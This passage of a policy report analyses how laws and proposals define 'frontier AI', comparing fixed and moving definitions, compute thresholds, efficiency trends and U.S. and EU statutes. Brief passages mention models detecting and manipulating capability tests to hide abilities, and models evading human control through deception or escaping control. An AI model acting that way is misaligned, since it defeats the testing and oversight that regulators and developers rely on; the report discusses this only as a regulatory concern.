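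Even with good tests, deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold takes judgement. The companies' thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the industry has not agreed on what these words mean. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Even if a model succeeds in a test, a would-be attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials to make a weapon. For this reason, the Forum's brief recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

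Developers have treated models as having crossed this threshold without being certain that they had. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI's executives expected some of their next models to reach the company's High level for biology. In July, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as a High model, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In practice, both companies apply the threshold as Anderljung and colleagues intended, to models that *could* have the capability.

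### What a developer can know, and when

The most obvious objection to a fixed definition is that nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to tell before training whether a planned model will fall under the rules, but they acknowledge that no rigorous method can predict this from the model's expected capabilities. Some of them preferred to define frontier development by its aim of producing new and broad capabilities, so that regulators would not have to assess danger first.

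Lawmakers and developers can partly address this difficulty. A law can use training compute as a first filter, and the paper suggests 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers can experiment on small versions of a planned model and test the full model at intervals during training. The difficulty is greatest for the first model with a given capability. Once a certain kind of training has produced that capability, a regulator has much better reason to expect it from a similar model. A fixed definition should therefore become easier to apply to later models with that capability, which are the ones a moving definition is most likely to miss.

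Tests can also miss abilities that users later bring out with better prompts or added tools. Anderljung and colleagues also mention fine-tuning the model and building it into a larger program. Google DeepMind tries to anticipate this by testing models with added software and extra computing power. It also sets "alert thresholds" to give itself time to respond if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

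For models already in use, Anderljung and colleagues recommend a light reassessment about every three months and the ability to withdraw a model quickly. Both work well for a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters much more for open-weight models, and it has to allow for tools that do not exist yet. No test can do that completely, so a regulator has to leave a safety margin, whose size will be partly a guess.

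Models may also behave differently during testing. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. If a model might be hiding an ability, a low score is weaker evidence that it is below a threshold, although a high score is still good evidence that it is above.

### Which dangers belong on the list

Someone has to decide which capabilities count as dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that an expert regulator could keep a list and revise it, but they see a risk of "regulatory creep", in which the regulator defines such capabilities more and more broadly. To address this, they suggest that the legislature name the factors the regulator must consider, such as the scale and probability of harms that would not have happened without the AI system. They add that estimating these would be extremely difficult and contentious.

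The Frontier Model Forum's report on risk taxonomy gives four conditions a risk must meet to belong in a safety framework. The model must add to the danger from existing tools, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible route to it, and it must be sudden or irreversible. These conditions exclude many real harms, such as discrimination in hiring, which laws can address after the fact. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has five criteria of its own, and that a capability must meet all of them.

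Developers' lists of dangerous capabilities have shrunk as well as grown. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025 because it did not fit the company's criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced and pointed out that the earlier framework had set a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. Google DeepMind still has a critical level for harmful manipulation, so a model whose only dangerous capability was manipulation would reach a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI. A law with a fixed definition could remove that inconsistency, but only if the legislature or a regulator decided what was on the list.

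### Dangerous narrow models

Biological design tools help scientists design proteins and other biological molecules. The 2023 definition excludes them, even when they are dangerous, because they are narrow models. Anderljung and colleagues themselves describe a case in which researchers instructed a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly.

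They exclude narrow models because the harms from these models are normally intended or at least foreseen, which makes targeted rules more suitable. They write that existing laws should already cover people who deliberately build dangerous narrow models, and that where the laws do not, amending them would be "appropriate and urgent". Courts would also find it easier to hold such developers liable, because their intentions are clearer.

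This is persuasive for a model that someone builds to find poisons, but less so for the drug-discovery system, which had a legitimate purpose until its users reversed its goal. Its developer might have foreseen the misuse but did not intend it, so a law against deliberately building dangerous models would not obviously apply.

The boundary between narrow and general models is also unclear. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that training data is broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. Ordinary internet text meets this standard, but weather data does not. A model trained on the genomes of thousands of species might have hundreds of uses, all in biology, and it is hard to say whether it is narrow or general. Anderljung and colleagues concede that such terms may be too vague for a regulation, and suggest that a regulator could instead list particular designs or behaviours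 that make something a foundation model.

A general model could operate a biological design tool for a non-expert who could not use it alone. The general model might then count as frontier because of what it can do with the tool, while the tool does not count, even though the user needs both. If the general model's developer blocks such requests, the user can pair the same tool with another general model.

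A legislature could remove the restriction to foundation models and define the frontier by dangerous capability alone. That definition would match the actual danger more closely, but it would apply rules written for general models to specialised scientific software. Searching such software broadly for unexpected abilities may make little sense. Separate rules for biological design tools would probably fit better. Until such rules exist, a law that copies the 2023 definition will not cover these tools, however dangerous they become.

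## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A rule that applies before training must be based on a quantity the developer already knows, and many rule-makers have chosen training compute. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compute threshold for a fixed definition and Schuett suggested one for a moving definition, but no single number can work for both definitions for long.

### Why rule-makers count operations

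A developer can calculate training compute from the plan for the run. For a language model, a common approximation is six operations times the number of parameters (the numbers in the weights file) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

One can also calculate the figure from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at its full rated speed. The run above would take 190,000 such chips a week at that speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model's design or data.

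Compute also roughly tracks a developer's financial resources. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $70 million, ten times as much as for 10<sup>25</sup>, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. Compute is also hard to manipulate because, with a given training method, a developer cannot reduce it without making the model worse, whereas it can deliberately make a model do badly on a test.

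Training compute is only indirectly linked to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text. Lower loss usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk. All three correlations are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler called compute a very crude proxy for risk, but they considered it the best first measure available.

### How a fixed number drifts

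If the largest training runs use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a model needs the same amount to acquire some dangerous capability, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP fits both the moving and the fixed definition.

If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they become ten times as large in about 1.5 years (log 10 / log 4.5). *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI, puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, which shortens that time to 1.4 years. At that rate, the largest runs grow from 10<sup>26</sup> to 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in two years. The rule then still covers a new model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even though that is 1/25 of the compute used by the largest runs.

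Meanwhile, better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the dangerous capability needs only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). A developer can then build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute that the rule specifies, and the rule does not apply to it. By that point, the threshold misses some models that a fixed definition would cover, while still including some that a moving definition would leave out.

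The threefold rate now looks slow. It comes from a study of the years 2012 to 2023 that covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, lists three estimates between about three- and fourfold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common scale of ability, estimates sixfold by one method and ninefold by another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

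The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each level of general ability between 2023 and 2025. Across levels, the median fall in compute was sixteenfold a year. A subjectively weighted average gave sixtyfold, which deserves less trust. This measure suits a fixed definition well, because it shows how little compute a later developer needs to reach a level that somebody else reached first.

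| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the figure | Time until 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP does the work of 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Older standard estimate | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, high end | 7 months |

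The estimates differ so much because many developers keep their training compute secret, and because models soon outgrow the benchmarks needed for long comparisons. There is also a dispute about what the figures measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs get larger. If that is right, savings shrink as runs get smaller, and each further tenfold reduction may take longer than the last. But the paper's experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and it extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger. The speed of the drift is therefore uncertain, but even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for a given capability falls below the threshold in less than four years.

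### How many models a fixed number covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of released models above various training compute thresholds up to 2028. It uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes widely cited, very expensive and heavily used ones, and fits the forecast to data from 2017 to 2023.

Kumar and Manning first projected the total compute used for AI worldwide, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this share among models of different sizes. In the historical data, each size class received roughly ten times as much compute in total as the class of models a tenth as large, so the biggest runs accounted for most of it. They let the largest run use between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute. Finally,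 they drew models at random until the compute in each class ran out, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
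| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals and the last is a yearly count, so comparing 165 with 15 overstates the difference. By the medians, about 48 new models pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2028 and about 34 pass 10<sup>26</sup>, compared with 15 near the top. Even so, the yearly number above a fixed threshold keeps rising, while the number near the top stays flat.

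Most of the models above the lower threshold would also be far behind the leaders. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is three models above 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP and 27 above 10<sup>27</sup>. If the largest run is only just above 10<sup>28</sup>, about five in six of the 165 models would have less than a tenth of its compute.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. The test only weakly supports the method, because they had fitted it to data that included those years, and some intervals were very wide. For models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128. The database omits obscure models, so the median forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high.

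Epoch AI's latest list contains 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 models by the end of 2024 and 45 by the end of 2025, so the count is almost exactly where they would have predicted for mid-2025. The true count could be higher, because the list includes another 22 models that might be above the threshold. The list can't be used to test their forecasts for later years.

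Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision. It inferred several others from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Those estimates use capability as a stand-in for compute, the reverse of what a regulator wants. A regulator can at least require developers to report the real figure.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. By 2030 the forecast rises to 235, with 61 and 528 in the same two scenarios. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use the same database and could share its errors.

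### Reinforcement learning, reasoning and distillation

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. The later stages, in which a developer refines the model, usually used about 1% as much compute, and measuring them again for every version would have been inconvenient. But such refinements could already improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

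Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 nevertheless outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks. A rule that counts only pre-training compute now leaves out an important source of ability. Counting compute from every stage is better, but it would still wrongly rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

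Different companies may also carry out different stages of training. Suppose one developer trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and publishes the weights, and another uses 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it further. Neither developer has used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but the resulting model has been trained with 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested minimal requirements for publishing the weights of models up to one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold.

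Reasoning models make training compute an even weaker proxy for capability. They often do better when they have more compute to work through a problem before answering, and none of it counts as training compute. The same model might miss a capability threshold when it answers immediately but reach it when it works for an hour. Maldonado points out that models with identical capabilities could therefore face different rules. A regulator could not easily add the compute used for answers to the training total, because the amount depends on the user. It makes more sense to test the model with extra compute, as Google DeepMind does.

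Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student's training compute is usually counted without the teacher's. For example, DistilBERT, a small early language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could have a student trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

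Distillation preserves less of the capability of large modern models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines students of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on its outputs. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese reasoning model, scored 71.5% on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The article tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold for a broad set of abilities and by much more for a narrow one. The narrow case matters most for a fixed definition, because a model can meet one with a single dangerous capability. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

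A rule could add the teacher model's training compute to the student's. New York's frontier law at first covered distilled models, but lawmakers removed the clause in March 2026, according to Maldonado. Simply adding the two would overstate the capability of the weak student with 1.5 billion parameters, because its total would include all of the teacher's compute.

DeepSeek-R1 shows that models with similar abilities can differ widely in training compute. It nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, but Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. On these figures, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cover o1 but not R1.

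### A threshold that falls

Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the FLOP threshold by a formula as new models improve on standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. This suits a fixed definition, because the threshold would fall along with the compute needed to reach a given capability.

The simplest version divides the threshold by a constant every year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP falls to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three years. If it improves tenfold a year, the threshold falls to 10<sup>23</sup>, which is 37 times lower than in the threefold case. Current estimates of the rate are so uncertain that a schedule written in advance could be badly wrong, so it is better to recalculate the threshold from actual benchmark results, as Anderljung and colleagues propose.

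That brings back some of the difficulty of measuring capability. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference point. A compute threshold that falls exactly as fast as efficiency improves is equivalent to a constant threshold in effective compute. They advise regulators against using this measure, because nobody agrees on how to calculate it and developers might have to reveal trade secrets. Both objections also apply to the formula. General benchmarks may also fail to show that distillation has reduced the compute needed for a single dangerous skill.

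A falling threshold eventually covers small developers. Chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI. Together with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of a given capability about 4.5-fold a year, so a capability that cost $70 million costs less than $1 million three years later. Heim and Koessler note that better efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, because training runs that use less compute become dangerous, but also a reason to raise it, because the rule burdens more people. They add that better defences may let the regulator lower the threshold more slowly.

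Anderljung and colleagues also consider comparing a planned model with the most capable model that tests have shown to be safe. The rules would apply only to models expected to outperform it. The comparison model changes, as in a moving definition, but the aim is to regulate models above a fixed level of danger. Once tests find a dangerous model, the threshold should stay below that model's capability, however many others surpass it. The weakness is that a developer has to predict which of two models will be better, and a smaller training run with a better algorithm or cleaner data may beat a larger one.

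### A band below the largest run

Under a moving definition, the compute threshold has to rise. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator finds the model trained with the most compute to date and, for the next three months, covers every new model trained with at least a tenth as much. Their median forecast is that a narrower band, within about a factor of three of the largest model's compute, would cover six to eight models a year, and a wider one, within about a factor of 32, would cover 20 to 24. Brundage and colleagues proposed a one-year band for capabilities, which corresponds to roughly a factor of five in compute if compute grows fivefold a year.

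The band gives the regulator a steady workload, but it selects models by training compute rather than capability. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which put the bottom of the band at a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A new model trained with as much compute as Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, would have been inside the band at 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same month as Grok-3 and was much more capable than that Gemini model, but it would probably have been outside the band. Its training compute was estimated at about 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, though the estimate could be off by a factor of three.

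If a definition sets its compute threshold relative to the largest training run, one company can raise the threshold for every developer with a single wasteful run. The threshold can also be hard to determine, because the largest run may be secret if the model is unreleased.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses another kind of moving threshold. It labels a model "frontier" if the model was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. The threshold rises as models trained with more compute appear, but a model that has qualified keeps the label. A law that used this definition would raise the threshold only for new models, and its list of covered models would grow every year.

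### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would keep the compute threshold but use it only as an initial filter. Developers would have to notify the regulator of any model above the threshold, and the model would have to undergo capability tests and a risk assessment. The results would determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, could apply from the start and be dropped if the tests showed they were unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks first whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full assessment only if it does.

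Such a rule supports a fixed definition of "frontier AI" if the tests measure dangerous capabilities, and a moving definition if they compare the model with its competitors.

It is acceptable for a filter to be too broad, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some tests and paperwork. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cover nearly one new model a week in 2028, which is a lot of work for a regulator but not an impossible amount. Under a fixed definition, a filter that is too narrow is worse, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the tests.

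Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about one order of magnitude, to allow for later improvements to models of the same size. Gains in training efficiency alone would use up that margin in 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, and in one year if it grows tenfold. They also want regulators to review the threshold at least every couple of months, and to add other measures, such as capability tests or numbers of users, as compute becomes a worse guide to capability. A high score on a capability test could then bring a model of any size under regulation, but someone would have to test the small models that the compute threshold was meant to let regulators ignore.

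## How laws and bills define the frontier

Most laws on frontier AI contain a compute threshold, but they use it differently. The European Union's AI Act treats exceeding the threshold as a sign that a model is among the most advanced. A 2023 executive order by President Biden used it as a proxy for dangerous capability. In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold alone defines a frontier model.

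### Two American attempts at a fixed definition

Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain or use biological and similar weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

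This definition was fixed because it did not compare a model with other models. The wording about easy modification suited open-weight models, since users can remove their safeguards. However, the minimum number of parameters would have excluded a small model with the same dangerous skill.

The description was too broad for a company to apply with confidence, so the order required the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it did, the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute was the only interim test for general-purpose models. The lower threshold covered some biological design tools that Anderljung and colleagues' definition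 leaves out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In May 2024, the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047 that covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on general benchmarks as a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. Unusually, this second criterion fixed a level of general ability, which later models could have reached with far less compute. Governor Newsom vetoed a later version of the bill that year.

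After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, lawmakers removed that alternative. In the final version, a model had to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. Capable models could therefore fall outside the category as they became cheaper to train, which the earlier wording would have prevented. At the current rate of chip improvement, $100 million buys about 3.3 times as much compute after three years, so the compute needed to reach a fixed cost threshold slowly rises without any decision by a regulator.

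### The European Union's moving definition and fixed number

The AI Act does not use the word "frontier". Its nearest category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The British government used almost the same wording for the Bletchley summit. This is a moving definition, because the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, and a very narrow one, because only models at or above that threshold qualify.

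Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if the model was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

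Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A developer planning a large training run may therefore have to give notice before the run ends.

The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Under *Article 51*, such changes are meant to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and possible reasons for them include algorithmic improvements and better hardware. Better hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

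The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the article. In practice, the EU therefore has a moving definition with a fixed threshold. The presumption continues to apply to a model above the threshold even after other models overtake it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 notable models will have passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2026, far more than could match the best.

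### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model above this threshold still qualifies after it becomes obsolete. The definition excludes any model below the threshold, even a dangerous one.

The lawmakers nevertheless had a moving frontier in mind. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) refer to a need to track the frontier of research without burdening smaller companies behind it. The Legislature also acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

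California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier of AI development. The department has to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training begins. All three criteria favour a compute threshold over a test of capability. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a department following these instructions will probably recommend a higher threshold. Models trained with compute between the old and new thresholds would then lose their frontier status, even though they would be no safer than before.

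The department can only advise, and the Legislature has to make the change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed this power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

Other parts of SB 53 do consider danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500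 million, which the law calls "large," must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. SB 53 therefore relies on capability thresholds that each company writes for itself, and these apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Smaller frontier developers have much lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. They do not have to publish risk assessments.

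California's wording leaves a gap when two companies share the training. Suppose again that two companies train a model in turn, with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The law counts both stages, so the model is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold, and neither company has. On the most natural reading, no frontier developer is responsible for this frontier model.

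Only the whistleblower protections extend to models below the threshold. They allow employees responsible for safety at a frontier developer to report a catastrophic risk from any foundation model. A small company whose only model is dangerous but below the threshold is not a frontier developer, so this part of the law doesn't cover it either.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost floor and the clause on distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed both and adopted California's wording, and Illinois's SB 315 has the same threshold, according to Maldonado. Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. In both states, as in California, a model keeps its frontier status when others overtake it.

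### Federal bills and the size of the developer

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but several bills would create one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Its original text used California's 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and sorted developers into tiers by revenue and spending. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Only very large ones would need a licensed independent organisation to assess whether their safety measures were good enough.

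Other proposals also combine a test of the model with a test of its developer.

| Law or proposal | Test of the model | Test of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), large developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
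| FRONTIER Act (July text), very large developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | "Very large" models | Yearly AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million in training compute | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

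The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to meet both of its conditions, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion on AI before it has anything to sell would not qualify. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory because either condition is enough. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework as the basis of a bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Under that bill, a developer's size would determine whether it has to prepare and report, but the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on roughly the scale in SB 53.

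The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains its two conditions. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi objects that a new system would start out exempt because it has no revenue from the previous year. The revenue test would cover established products but leave out the newest models, which a moving definition is meant to catch first.

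Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Any change could therefore only release developers from the rules. Zvi recounts an early criticism that the bill threatened open-source developers because the regulator could move the thresholds.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also contains a contradiction. The Under Secretary must set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of better algorithms, which is the aim of a fixed definition. As training becomes more efficient, the Under Secretary would need to lower the compute threshold to keep covering equally dangerous models, but would have no power to do so.

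The July text also changed California's definition of catastrophic risk in a way that could matter for developers that trail the leaders. In California, the risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, unless similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, so help that other AI models already give still counts. The federal version refers to "assistance that is not publicly available". Once anyone can download an open-weight model that gives the same help, a developer could argue that its own model's help no longer counts. A court might reject that argument, because it would make California's exception for information from other sources, which the bill repeats, largely redundant. If a court accepted it, the set of models that could pose a catastrophic risk under the bill would change with what rivals publish, even though the compute threshold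 stayed the same.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill on 19 November. The revised version would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original would have barred them from adding new duties in several areas. The bill's text was still not out a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version adds disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

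The two newest proposals would give the government stronger powers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these bills by what the government could do, not by which models each covers. But coverage matters more when the government has stronger powers. If the definition in a reporting law is too narrow, the government misses some reports, but the same mistake in a licensing law could allow a dangerous model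 to be released without approval.

Critics also worry about definitions that are too broad. In October 2026, David Sacks, the technology investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, objected that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would come to cover ordinary start-ups. Available figures support this. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, renting chips for such a training run costs about $7 million, and at the present rate of chip improvement the cost would fall after three years to about $2 million, which many start-ups can raise.

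A condition on revenue or spending largely meets the objection. If California lowered its threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> but kept the $500 million condition, a typical start-up would have to publish some basic facts and report incidents, but would not need a safety framework. But the heavier duties would then depend on a company's finances. A small company could release a model that can build cyberattack tools without having to assess it, while a rich one would still have to report on models that nobody considers dangerous. If Kumar and Manning's forecasts are right, raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> would only delay the problem.

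### Three models under two laws

Suppose three developers release models on the same day. The first is a closed model, the best in the world, from a company with $10 billion in revenue. The second is an open-weight model that is six months behind the first in every field. The third is a small model distilled from the second. It is mediocre at most things but as good as the second at cyberattack, and its training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations, not counting those used to train the second. Suppose also that all three can build complete cyberattack tools on their own, and that this ability is the capability threshold under a fixed definition.

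| | Leading closed model | Open-weight model | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Moving definition with a one-year band | Frontier | Frontier | Not frontier |
| Fixed definition based on cyberattack | Frontier | Frontier | Frontier |
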